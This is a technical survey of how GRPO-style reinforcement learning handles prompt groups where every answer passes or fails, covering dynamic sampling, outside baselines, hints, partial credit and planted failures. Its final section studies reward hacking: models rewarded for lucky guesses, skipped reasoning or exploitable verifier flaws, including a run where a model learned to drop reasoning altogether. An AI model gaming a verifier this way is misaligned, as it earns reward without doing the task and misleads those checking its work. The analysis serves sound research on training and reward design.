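Dynamic sampling can select for properties other than mixed rewards. In *LSPO*, Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025) discard uniform groups and then rank the remaining prompts by the average length of their answers. They keep the shortest 30% and those between the 65th and 95th percentiles, which they estimate requires about 60% more generation. After 24 hours of training, average accuracy was 0.7 to 2.4 points higher than with discarding only uniform groups, across two models and three training algorithms.

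### Dropping a group and refilling its place

Dynamic sampling combines two operations with different effects. If the recipe has no KL penalty or entropy bonus, dropping a uniform group changes nothing unless the software then averages over only the remaining groups, which makes the update larger without changing its direction.

Refilling the empty places changes the mixture of prompts in the batch. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset have a success rate of 50% and the other half 5%. With eight answers per prompt, 99.2% of groups for the medium prompts are mixed, but only 33.7% for the hard ones. On average, a batch of 512 groups then contains:

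| Groups in the batch | Without refilling | With refilling |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, medium prompts | 254 | 382 |
| Mixed, hard prompts | 86 | 130 |
| Uniform | 172 | 0 |

Hard prompts make up half the batch at first but only a quarter after refilling. Among mixed groups, however, medium prompts outnumber hard ones by about three to one in both columns, because the uniform groups never contributed to the reward-based update. Refilling therefore works much like drawing a larger batch, here about 771 prompts, and leaving the uniform groups in. Its main advantage over the larger batch is that the number of mixed groups stays constant as uniform groups become more common.

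A fair test therefore compares dynamic sampling with a run that generates the same number of answers, not one with the same number of steps. A model trained on 512 mixed groups per step should learn more per step than one trained on 340, even if filtering itself has no benefit.

The change in mixture matters more when the recipe includes a KL penalty. The penalty applies to every answer in the batch, so after refilling it applies to fewer hard prompts relative to medium ones. A trainer can preserve the original proportions by replacing each dropped prompt with one from the same category. In the example, this requires about 1,020 prompts per step instead of 771, because two-thirds of the groups for hard prompts are uniform.

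### Skipping prompts that will probably be uniform

Dynamic sampling pays for answers and then throws many of them away. A method named GRESO avoids some of this waste by predicting which groups will be uniform. *ThinkPrior* (2026) and *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) both summarize the procedure, which amounts to:

1. Record the rewards each time the run visits a prompt.
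2. Before the next visit, use this record to decide at random whether to skip the prompt, with a higher chance of skipping if its past groups were uniform.
3. Generate answers only for the prompts that remain.

Chen and colleagues report that GRESO speeds up training significantly but doesn't improve the final model. This is to be expected from a method that mostly skips groups that would produce no update.

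The method saves nothing until it has a history of answers to each prompt. *ThinkPrior* points out that generating these answers uses part of the training budget, even when they come from uniform groups and teach the model nothing. If a dataset is so large that the run visits each prompt only once, the history never becomes useful.

Skipping also loses some informative prompts. Three consecutive groups of eight are all uniform 29% of the time at a success rate of 5%, and 98% of the time at 0.1%, so a prompt with three uniform groups may still be useful. Skipping at random instead of permanently lets such prompts return and gives the model another chance at prompts it couldn't solve earlier.

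*Prompt replay* (2026) instead uses the history to return more often to prompts with a success rate near 50%. This wasted fewer answers and sped up early progress. But with aggressive reuse, accuracy could level off sooner and end up no higher than without replay. Prompts near 50% produce the largest average immediate updates, but repeating them leaves less training on the rest of the dataset.

*Prompt replay* warns that Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy can improve even under spurious rewards, so a gain on this model may not come from the method being tested. *LSPO* and *Reinforce-Ada* rely partly on Qwen2.5-Math for their evidence, but they also report gains on other models.

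### Sampling more answers to hard prompts

Filters respond to a uniform group by giving up on the prompt, at least for that step. Reinforce-Ada, the method of Xiong and colleagues, keeps sampling instead. In its most successful version, each step has five parts:

1. Sample a round of answers to every prompt in the batch.
2. Stop sampling for prompts that have enough correct and enough wrong answers.
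3. Sample another round for the rest, and continue until every prompt is finished or has reached 32 answers.
4. Estimate each prompt's success rate from all its answers, and use it as the baseline.
5. Select four answers per prompt, two correct and two wrong if possible, and update the model on these.

Hard prompts get more attempts, because a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability p takes an average of 1/p attempts to get one correct answer. If p is 5%, 32 attempts yield at least one correct answer 81% of the time, compared with 19% for a group of four. The update still uses only four answers, so all the extra compute goes to generation.

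The method also divides each prompt's update by its estimated success rate. This changes the objective from the average success rate to the average logarithm of the success rate. Raising one prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% then counts as much as raising another's from 50% to 100%.

Across four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this version of Reinforce-Ada scored 1.1 to 2.3 points higher than GRPO with four answers per prompt. On the smallest model, it reached 47.6%, but GRPO with 16 answers reached 47.3%. Most of the gain on that model therefore seems to come from generating more answers. Reinforce-Ada needed about eight to ten answers per prompt on average, so its main benefit is efficiency.

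Each step took 2.8 times as long as GRPO with four answers per prompt on the smallest model, and 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter one. The amount of sampling needed for the smallest model fell during training, then rose after about 300 steps, when wrong answers became rare and finding them took more samples. A faster version estimates success rates from earlier visits to each prompt and divides the sampling budget in advance. It took only 1.3 times as long per step as GRPO on the smallest model but reached 46.5%.

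Impossible prompts waste the most samples, since each uses all 32 attempts and produces no update. Stopping after a success also biases the estimated success rate upward. If sampling stopped at the first correct answer, a prompt with a true success rate of 5% would have an average estimated rate of 16%. Reinforce-Ada checks whether to stop only after complete rounds, which makes the bias smaller. Dividing by the success rate also gives more weight to lucky guesses on hard prompts.

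### Bias in the group mean

Discarding uniform groups also affects the statistics of those that remain. Over all groups, the average of the group mean is exactly p. But a mixed group of eight contains at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 0.125. For a prompt with a success rate of 5%, the baseline is therefore too high in every mixed group. Its average over mixed groups is:

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G) = 0.05/0.337 = 0.149

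Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyze this effect in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* by comparing each answer's mean-centered advantage with its reward minus the true success rate. In mixed groups, the advantage is too low on average for every prompt with a success rate below 50% and too high for every one above 50%. In the example, it is too low by 0.099. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias, and that the bias can occur with graded rewards if the trainer discards groups whose rewards are close together.

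The title of Yang and colleagues' paper is broader than its result. They state that the group mean is unbiased across all groups and becomes biased only when the analysis leaves out uniform groups. Ordinary GRPO includes the zero advantages from uniform groups in its average, so the theorem doesn't show that mean-centering pushes the model in the wrong direction.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy and uses it to give harder prompts more weight and easier ones less. They report higher accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Since the method favors hard prompts, this gain could come from the new weighting rather than from correcting a bias.

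### Larger penalties for wrong answers

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) treats right and wrong answers separately. Its theorem follows from working out when a given answer belongs to a mixed group, meaning one with both right and wrong answers.

A wrong answer is in a mixed group if at least one of the other G − 1 answers is right, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^(G−1). Otherwise the group is all-failed and the answer's advantage is zero. The average over all groups therefore equals this probability times the average over mixed groups. Leaving out the uniform groups multiplies the average advantage of a wrong answer by:

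1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

By the same reasoning, a right answer is in a mixed group unless all the others are right too, so its average advantage grows by a factor of:

1 / (1 − p^(G−1))

For G = 8 and p = 0.05, the first factor is 1/(1 − 0.95^7) = 1/0.302 = 3.31, and the second, 1/(1 − 0.05^7), is practically 1. With GRPO's division, the average advantage of a wrong answer goes from −0.12 to −0.41, and a right answer's stays at +2.35. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling teaches the model to avoid its observed mistakes rather than to learn from its rare successes.

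The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion by itself, because filtering also changes how many answers of each kind remain:

| G = 8, p = 5% | All groups | Mixed groups only | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 5% | 14.9% | 2.97 |
| Average advantage of a right answer | +2.35 | +2.35 | 1.00 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 95% | 85.1% | 0.90 |
| Average advantage of a wrong answer | −0.12 | −0.41 | 3.31 |

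Multiplying share by advantage gives the total weight on each kind of answer. The total for right answers rises from 0.117 to 0.349, and the negative total for wrong answers grows by the same amount. The two totals are equal in size because the advantages within any group sum to zero. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this balance in detail. Filtering doesn't change the advantages within a mixed group, so in a group with one success, each wrong answer gets −0.38 with or without dynamic sampling.

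The balance holds when every answer has equal weight. DAPO instead gives every token equal weight, so if wrong answers are longer than right ones, their total penalty is larger. This imbalance comes from how DAPO treats length and would exist without filtering.

### Should successes count for more?

Gan and colleagues propose DA3PO, which doubles the advantage of correct answers in every group where fewer than half the answers are correct. They tested it with 16 answers per prompt on seven mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 34.6% with DAPO to 39.6% with DA3PO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 41.5% to 46.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying the advantage by 2.5 instead of 2 gave smaller gains. The scores come from each method's best checkpoint, so the exact differences are less certain.

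These large improvements don't confirm the explanation. With 16 answers and a success rate of 40%, the theorem's factor for wrong answers is practically 1, yet DA3PO doubles the advantage of correct answers in most groups. The experiment supports giving more weight to successes on harder prompts, but it doesn't show that dynamic sampling created a need for it.

Yu and colleagues tried the opposite change, dividing the advantages of all correct answers by ten while training a 7-billion-parameter model with eight answers per prompt. The model became more likely than one trained with GRPO to solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts, especially when that number was large. Multiplying these advantages by ten instead made the model's answers less varied and lowered its success rate over many attempts.

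Reducing the weight of successes had its own risk, because the number of problems the model never solved could rise suddenly late in training. The two papers used different models and made changes of very different sizes. A difference in measurement doesn't explain their conflicting results, because DA3PO also improved the chance of at least one success in several attempts. Whether right answers on hard prompts need more weight still has to be tested for each training recipe.

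### Combining the methods in one recipe

*Confucius3-Math* combines several of these choices in one recipe. Wu and colleagues trained the model in three stages. They used GRPO in the first, then used dynamic sampling and recovered surplus groups in the other two. In these later stages, they also dropped the division by the standard deviation and multiplied each mean-centered reward by a factor that depends on the group's average.

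With rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, that factor is 1.256 − 0.256 × (group mean). It is 1.46 when 10% of a prompt's answers are right and 1.05 when 90% are, so the harder prompt gets about 39% more weight. The factor multiplies right and wrong answers equally, so their totals stay balanced.

The whole run took 13,109 GPU hours, which Wu and colleagues price at $26,000. So heavy oversampling is affordable for a model of this size, but the number of training steps is a poor guide to the cost of such a run. Trainers who compare recipes should also report the number of generated answers and the mixture of prompts before and after refilling.

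## Getting a signal when every answer fails or every answer passes

Filtering and resampling replace uniform groups with mixed ones. A trainer can instead keep a uniform group and give its answers nonzero advantages. Since the answers all passed or all failed, ranking them requires information other than their rewards.

### A baseline from outside the group

The simplest option uses only the shared result. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, however the rest of the group did:

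A = 2r − 1

This signal is twice the difference between the reward and a fixed baseline of 0.5. Training now makes every answer in a group less likely if they all fail and more likely if they all pass.

Nie and colleagues prove that the penalties in all-failed groups raise the success rate on average. Probabilities add up to 1, so right answers gain when wrong ones lose. Let C and W again be the average gradients for right and wrong answers, taken over everything the model might write. Since p × C + (1 − p) × W = 0:

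−W = p/(1 − p) × C

At a success rate of 5%, penalizing a wrong answer therefore has, on average, 1/19 of the effect of rewarding a right one. At 0.1%, it has about 1/1000 of the effect. Each penalty still makes a full-sized change to the parameters, but nearly all of that change is noise that cancels out only over many answers.

A penalty also doesn't identify a better answer. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, another wrong answer 39% of the time and the right one 1% of the time. If training lowers the first to 50% and the other two keep their proportions, the second wrong answer rises to 48.75% and the right one to only 1.25%, so almost all the freed probability goes to another wrong answer.

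Penalizing a whole answer discourages its good parts too. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, sampled answers to 500 MATH problems and had a language model judge each reasoning step without knowing whether the final answer was right. The model judged 51.5% of the steps in the failed answers to be correct. When a group includes some right answers, those that contain the same steps partly offset the penalty, but a group in which every answer fails has no right answers to offset it.

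Despite these weaknesses, the fixed baseline did very well in one setting. Nie and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on GSM8K for 200 steps, with five to seven random seeds per method. The untrained model scored 25.5%:

| Answers per prompt | Group mean, with division | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

Missing information can't fully explain the gap at four answers. For any one prompt, the two methods' average updates point in the same direction, and Nie and colleagues calculate that the fixed baseline's is only 1.4 times as strong at a success rate of 25%. They conclude that getting some update from every group is what matters. The very small batches may have made this more important. Each step used four groups, and 69% of groups were uniform in the run they logged. At that rate, nearly a quarter of steps would contain no mixed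 group.

The way the test scored answers may also have widened the gap. On a separate test with sampled answers to 200 of the questions, the untrained model got 81.4% right, and Nie and colleagues don't explain why this is so far above the 25.5% on the main test. If the main test missed many correct solutions because of their length or format, much of the improvement may have been in how the model presented its answers. On the separate test, the fixed baseline led by 93.2% to 85.3%.

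The advantage also didn't appear in every test. A 2-billion-parameter model stayed at 17.4%, and with eight answers per prompt, the fixed baseline scored 29.3% on MATH-500, compared with 32.3% for the group mean. The simplest fix is therefore worth trying when groups and batches are small and the model already succeeds fairly often, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general replacement.

An outside baseline can also differ from prompt to prompt. Nie and colleagues mention SPO, a method that keeps a running estimate of each prompt's value, but they don't test it. If the estimated success rate is 5%, every answer in an all-failed group would get −0.05 and every answer in an all-passed group would get +0.95. An expected failure causes only a small update, which keeps the noise down. But the estimate takes several visits to the prompt to become reliable, and it goes out of date as the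 model changes.

### Weighting tokens by their entropy

RL-ZVP, from Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, treats mixed groups as GRPO does and changes only the uniform ones. It gives each token its own advantage based on the entropy Hₜ at that position, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens:

- all-passed group: Aₜ = α × Hₜ
- all-failed group: Aₜ = −α × (H_max − Hₜ)

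H_max is the highest entropy in the answer, and α sets the overall strength. If α is 0.1, tokens with entropies of 2, 0.5 and 0 get +0.2, +0.05 and 0 when every answer passed. If every answer failed and H_max is 2, they get 0, −0.15 and −0.2. The reasoning is that high-entropy tokens are often points where the model chooses between lines of argument. The method reinforces these choices when every answer passed. When every answer failed, it penalizes them little or not at all, and mostly discourages the tokens the model was most certain about.

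Le and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. RL-ZVP beat GRPO by an average of 2.8 points on the smaller model and 5.2 on the larger. It also beat dynamic sampling and GRESO on most benchmarks, even when those methods generated three to five times as many answers. Under GRPO, the larger model's accuracy fell sharply during the first 200 updates before recovering, so part of RL-ZVP's gain on that model may come from avoiding this drop.

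Most of the gain came from the token weights. On three benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 46.8% with GRPO and 49.9% with RL-ZVP, but only 46.9% when whole answers in uniform groups were given +1 or −1. This seems to conflict with the large gain that Nie and colleagues found, although Le and colleagues used much larger batches, which would rarely lack mixed groups. The strength setting, α, mattered just as much. RL-ZVP's 3.1-point gain over GRPO disappeared with α at 0.05, fell to 1.4 points at 0.2 and became a one-point loss at 0.3.

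*Beyond Entropy* (2026) disputes RL-ZVP's use of entropy to weight tokens, arguing that entropy measures uncertainty and can't separate right tokens from wrong ones. For example, in a failed answer, RL-ZVP penalizes a correct sum most heavily if the model was sure of it. The paper's alternative, CPO, weights tokens by a contrastive measure designed to track correctness. When both methods learned only from uniform groups, CPO scored 3.2 points higher on average.

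Rewarding all-passed groups can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. If the model nearly always succeeds, the reward pushes almost equally on every possible answer, so it has almost no average effect. But each update still makes the answers the model happened to sample slightly more likely than equally good ones it didn't, and over many updates this can reduce variety. Entropy fell during RL-ZVP training, but Le and colleagues interpret this as growing confidence because accuracy and answer length kept rising.

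### Virtual rewards

He and colleagues, who introduced the Advantage Collapse Rate, propose to restore a spread of rewards by inventing some. Their method, AVSPO, adds "virtual" rewards that belong to no answer and uses them only to compute the group's mean and standard deviation:

1. Measure the share c of uniform groups in the batch, and continue only if it exceeds a threshold, which starts at 50% and changes during training.
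2. Give each uniform group K virtual rewards, where K is G × √c rounded up.
3. In an all-passed group, space them evenly between 1 and 0. In an all-failed group, space them evenly from 0.1 down toward 0.
4. Compute the advantages of the real answers from the mean and standard deviation of all G + K rewards.

If c is 55% and G is 8, then K is 6. In an all-failed group, the 14 rewards have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.034, so every real answer gets −0.73. In an all-passed group, the mean is 0.786 and the standard deviation is 0.295, so every real answer gets +0.73.

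The two values match because the division removes the scale of the virtual rewards, so starting from 0.5 instead of 0.1 in the failed group would change nothing. The eight real answers still share one advantage, so AVSPO ranks none of them above another. The method amounts to an outside baseline whose strength depends on how common uniform groups are. The shared advantage ranges from ±0.35 with one virtual reward to ±0.81 with eight, and a trainer could assign those values directly.

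In tests on models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, AVSPO cut the share of uniform groups from 28–45% to 11–18%, a relative reduction of 58% to 63%. Accuracy rose by four to six points without any extra generated answers. The accuracy gain is better evidence that the method helps, because a group with virtual rewards always has a nonzero spread. He and colleagues acknowledge that the new updates are biased relative to GRPO's, but argue that a biased update is better than none.

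### Hints and partial solutions

A shared penalty has little useful effect when the success rate is close to zero. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) introduces ERPO, which adjusts the sampling temperature for prompts that keep producing groups where every answer passes or every answer fails, but this can only find answers the model could already produce. A hint gives the model more information, and if it raises the success rate from 0.1% to 30%, the chance that a group of eight contains both passing and failing answers rises from 0.8% to 94%.

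Many mathematics datasets include worked solutions that can serve as hints. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses them as follows:

1. Train on every problem once without hints.
2. For each problem with no right answer, reveal the first part of the reference solution on the next pass through the data.
3. Keep an answer written with the hint only if it scores higher than every answer written without one.
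4. Choose the next hint according to whether the model solved the problem.

The check in step 3 guards against hints that confuse the model. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts how much of the solution to reveal for each problem, which can bring almost any problem to a useful success rate. With equal training compute, this beat revealing a fixed length, and the smallest models gained most. The method needs reference solutions and a reliable verifier, and it can't help when the model can't follow the solution. A hint that is too long also changes the task. In the extreme case in *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), the prompt contains the whole solution and the model only has to verify it.

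HiLL, from *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains a second model to write the hints. This model receives the problem, one of the failed answers and the reference solution, and proposes several hints. HiLL samples new answers under each hint and replaces the all-failed group with the best of the new groups. It scores hints on whether they produce a group with both passing and failing answers, and on whether what the first model learns should transfer to the problem without a hint.

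The main difficulty with all these methods is getting improvement on the hinted problem to transfer to the original. If the hint stays in the prompt when the trainer computes the update, the model improves on the hinted problem, and it improves on the original only if what it learned generalizes. If the trainer removes the hint first, the model learns on the original prompt, but from an answer it would almost never have produced there.

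Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured transfer directly in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their method, ZPPO, uses a 27-billion-parameter teacher to help models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. When a model fails at least five of eight attempts at a question, ZPPO creates two new prompts. One contains a correct answer from the teacher and a wrong one from the model, in random order and without revealing which is which. The other lists the model's wrong answers and labels them as wrong. The model answers both prompts itself, so training never treats the teacher's text as a target. The original question returns later without help.

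Lee and colleagues tracked questions that a 2-billion-parameter model had failed on all eight attempts and that were repeated at least once. Under ZPPO, the model later answered 28% of these questions correctly at least half the time without any help in the prompt, compared with 4% under GRPO with the same schedule of repeats.

The method needed the wrong answer in the prompt. When the prompt contained only the teacher's correct answer, the model mostly copied it, and benchmark scores fell below those of GRPO. Labeling the two answers as the teacher's and the model's had the same effect. The method still worked when the software removed the final results from both answers and left the reasoning, so the benefit doesn't depend on seeing the final result.

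### Reference answers as training targets

A trainer can also put a correct answer straight into the group. With seven failures and one reference answer, GRPO gives the reference an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. Unlike a penalty, this identifies a better answer. But the argument that group comparisons point in the right direction on average assumes that the model produced every answer, and it didn't produce the reference. The update is closer to supervised training on the reference with a large weight. If the model assigns the reference a very low probability, the update can pull it far from its usual way of writing, which is why Lee and colleagues kept the teacher's answers out of the group.

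Other methods use supervised training explicitly. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions. RSTG trains the model to imitate the teacher whenever every answer in a group fails. Both are consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that supervised training quickly improves the model on prompts where reinforcement learning stalls. But with either method, the model may learn the teacher's answers without learning to solve other kinds of problems.

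*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) uses the model's own revisions in place of a teacher. The model revises its answer after being told only whether it was right or wrong, and training moves the original model's token probabilities toward the reviser's. In wrong answers, the two sets of probabilities differ mainly on a few tokens, which suggests both where the error is and what to write instead. The method can't help if the model still can't tell where it went wrong after learning that its answer was wrong.

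### Partial credit

Eight failed answers are rarely equally bad, and a finer reward can rank them. For programming tasks, the reward might be the share of tests a program passes. If seven programs pass three of ten tests and one passes four, the rewards in the group are no longer all the same.

But the finer reward creates near-ties. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the program with four passes an advantage of +2.65, the same as a complete solution would get among seven complete failures. A recipe that gives partial credit should therefore leave out the division or set a minimum value for the denominator.

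The extra points must also measure progress on the task. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the required box earns −1 and an answer without a box earns −2. If all eight answers are wrong and one lacks the box, GRPO gives each of the other seven an advantage of +0.38. Training then makes those seven wrong answers more likely because they used the box.

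Scoring the reasoning itself avoids this problem but takes more compute. ProcessThinker samples continuations from each step of an answer and scores the step by how often they succeed. These scores can show that one failed answer went wrong at the end and another at the start. If the model can't solve the problem from any step, every score is still zero. PROGRS instead ranks the wrong answers in a group by adding a bonus for the quality of their reasoning, so it depends on a reliable judge of reasoning.

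### Planted failures

When every answer in a group passes, the model has no bad answer to learn from. This matters most for failures too rare to turn up in training, such as endless repetition, where a model repeats the same text until it runs out of space. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produces this failure on purpose.

They use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break down a model's internal activity into many separate features. To find those linked to repetition, they compared the activity at a token's first appearance in a loop with that at its last. Strengthening these features made normal answers repetitive, and weakening them reduced repetition. Training then works as follows:

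1. Sample G − 1 answers normally.
2. Sample one more while adding the repetition feature to the model's internal activity at each token.
3. Score all G answers and compute the advantages as usual.

With seven passing answers and one planted failure, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. A failure that might otherwise appear once in several hundred groups now appears in every group. If the seven normal answers all fail, a right-or-wrong reward gives the planted failure zero as well, so all eight answers still have the same reward.

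Deng and colleagues tested this on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, measuring repetition on about 10,000 separate prompts. Repetition fell sharply early in training and kept falling to a very low level, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. Scores on a multilingual mathematics test were 1.4 to 5.9 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the two larger models scored 1.0 and 1.5 points lower on IFEval.

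The method suits failures that are easy to cause. Deng and colleagues first tried to plant good answers, but strengthening features could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent. Awkward text does less harm in a planted bad answer, because the model learns to avoid that answer. Training could still discourage repetition that users want, because the same features are active when a user asks the model to repeat something. The normal answers also all receive the same reward, so the model doesn't learn which of them is best.

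### The remedies side by side

Lee and colleagues added many of these methods to the same GRPO recipe, which also brought hard prompts back for later practice. They trained on questions about images, so the text and video benchmarks show how well the learning carries over to other tasks. These are average scores for a model with 0.8 billion parameters:

| Method | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
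| GRPO, 8 answers per prompt | 28.7 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| GRPO, 16 answers per prompt | 29.0 | 46.0 | 50.6 |
| RL-ZVP | 29.0 | 45.8 | 50.7 |
| Hints | 28.8 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| Partial solutions | 27.1 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| ReLIFT | 28.1 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| RSTG | 27.5 | 47.6 | 49.1 |
| ProcessThinker | 30.7 | 47.6 | 50.7 |
| ZPPO | 33.1 | 50.3 | 52.9 |

RL-ZVP gained much less here than in the experiments by Le and colleagues, but it did about as well as doubling the number of answers and needed no extra generation. Trying it therefore takes little extra compute beyond a few runs to tune its strength.

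ReLIFT and RSTG improved results on images but worsened them on text and video, and the pattern was the same with a 2-billion-parameter model. Supervised training on reference answers is therefore a better choice for a narrow task than for a general model. Hints also worsened results on video, but by less. Before using hints in a full training run, a trainer should check on a few hundred problems that success with a hint leads to later success without one.

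ZPPO had the best scores, but Lee and colleagues designed it, and it needs a much stronger teacher model during training. When the teacher had 4 billion parameters instead of 27 billion, the 2-billion-parameter model's average gain over its untrained version fell from 4.3 points to 2.8. ZPPO's lead over GRPO also shrank as the trained model grew, to between 0.8 and 2.7 points at 9 billion parameters. Partial credit needs no teacher if a program can measure real progress, for example with a well-designed set of tests.

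All-passed groups are seldom worth as much effort, because the model has already learned what the verifier can check. Adding failed answers to them is worthwhile when the trainer knows of a specific rare fault, can produce it on demand and has a reward that detects it.

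## Hard prompts where one lucky or dishonest answer is rewarded

Sometimes seven honest attempts at a hard prompt fail and the eighth answer passes because the model guessed, skipped the work or found a gap in the verifier. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and gives each honest attempt −0.38.

If three honest answers to an easier prompt pass along with the exploit, each of the four gets an advantage of +1, so the exploit has a quarter of the group's positive weight instead of all of it. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation lowers a lone exploit's advantage, but the exploit is still the only answer that training reinforces.

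### Verifier errors on unsolvable prompts

Suppose the model can't solve a prompt at all, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability f. A group of eight then contains at least one wrongly rewarded answer with probability 1 − (1 − f)^8, which is 7.7% when f is 1% and 34% when f is 5%. If the model sometimes succeeds, real successes dilute the mistakes. With f at 1% and a verifier that never rejects a right answer:

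| True success rate | Mixed groups of eight | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 1% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 16% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 8.5% | 91% |
| 0% | 7.7% | 100% |

The same verifier does almost no harm on prompts of medium difficulty, but on prompts that the model solves 1% of the time, about half of the rewards it gives are mistaken.

These figures assume that errors are independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's errors on eight answers to the same prompt, though the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. If false positives are correlated, they would affect fewer groups, but several answers in each.

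Error rates also vary widely between verifiers. On 500 problems from MATH, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, while a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. At that rate, 96% of groups of eight answers to an unsolvable prompt would contain both accepted and rejected answers, even though all eight were wrong.

A false positive does more harm if the model can learn to cause it. If the verifier accepts wrong answers purely at random, no kind of answer to an unsolvable prompt gets more reward on average than another, so the updates cancel on average. On solvable prompts, random errors multiply the mean-centered signal by 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by adding artificial errors while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write code, with eight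 sampled answers per prompt. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 20.8% without errors. With the multiplier at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

An error tied to a feature of the answer is more dangerous, because every false positive pushes the model in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted any answer with a chosen feature. With one such feature, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Another feature worked only half the time, and the model didn't learn to use it because it offered too little advantage over ordinary answers. On a prompt the model almost never solves, the same unreliable feature could be the model's best option.

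### Right answers with bad reasoning

A verifier that checks only final answers rewards lucky guesses, even if it never makes a mistake. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had a 32-billion-parameter model examine the reasoning in correct answers from three language models. It found flaws in 20% to 40% of these answers, and flaws were most common on problems the models rarely solved. When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

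*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that multiple-choice questions make guessing much easier. A model that guesses at random among four options gets at least one right answer in 90% of groups of eight answers, and with ten options it does so in 57%. In a small manual check by Ding and colleagues, 10 of 20 correct multiple-choice answers had unreliable reasoning, compared with 5 of 40 correct answers to competition problems without options.

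### Training on easy, medium and hard problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests directly what hard prompts do to a model. The experiments sorted MATH problems by sampling eight answers to each from the untrained model. A problem was easy if all eight passed, medium if some did and hard if none did. "Hard" therefore includes problems that the model can solve occasionally. Separate GRPO runs on each subset gave these average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

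| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.91 | 36.13 | 21.30 |
| All | 37.63 | 46.68 | 20.81 |
| Easy | 33.57 | 42.99 | 20.80 |
| Medium | 38.08 | 47.64 | 21.29 |
| Hard | 31.88 | 35.45 | 19.74 |

Training on medium problems alone worked about as well as training on the full set, with a lead of less than a point. The paper gives two different averages for the smallest model's full-data run, 37.63 and 36.67. After training on the hard subset, both Qwen models scored within a point of where they started, so on average they learned little from it.

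Averages over a subset can hide opposite effects, so the next experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single problem at a time. There were ten runs for each level of difficulty. The untrained model averaged 31.1 in this test:

| Training problem | Average of ten runs | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 35.1 | 33.4 | 36.2 |
| Medium | 35.5 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| Hard | 32.6 | 26.0 | 39.8 |

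Three of the hard problems never produced a reward, and the runs trained on them finished with scores between 31.2 and 33.1, close to the untrained model. The model learned to answer the other seven almost every time, but the effect on its performance elsewhere varied widely. Two of these runs finished below the untrained model, at 26.0 and 29.5. Another gained slightly on average but lost about seven points on AMC, a set of competition problems, and five on MATH-500.

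Training on some hard problems helped. On one, the reward rose from 0.00 to 0.99 while the model's MATH-500 score rose from 64.0% to 70.2% and its overall average reached 35.5. The highest score of all 30 runs also came from a problem labeled hard, but it is weaker evidence because the model already solved that problem 43% of the time when training began. A model with that success rate would fail eight times in a row only about 1% of the time, so the label was probably due to bad luck. Each problem had only one run, so nobody knows how much of each result would repeat.

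The clearest case of harm involves a geometry problem. The model sometimes gave the correct number with no reasoning, and the verifier rewarded it. Over 58 steps of training on this problem, the average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, mostly in the first 20 steps. Accuracy then fell on other problems, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC. The model had learned to skip reasoning everywhere. Because answers became shorter before accuracy fell, a sudden drop in length is a useful warning.

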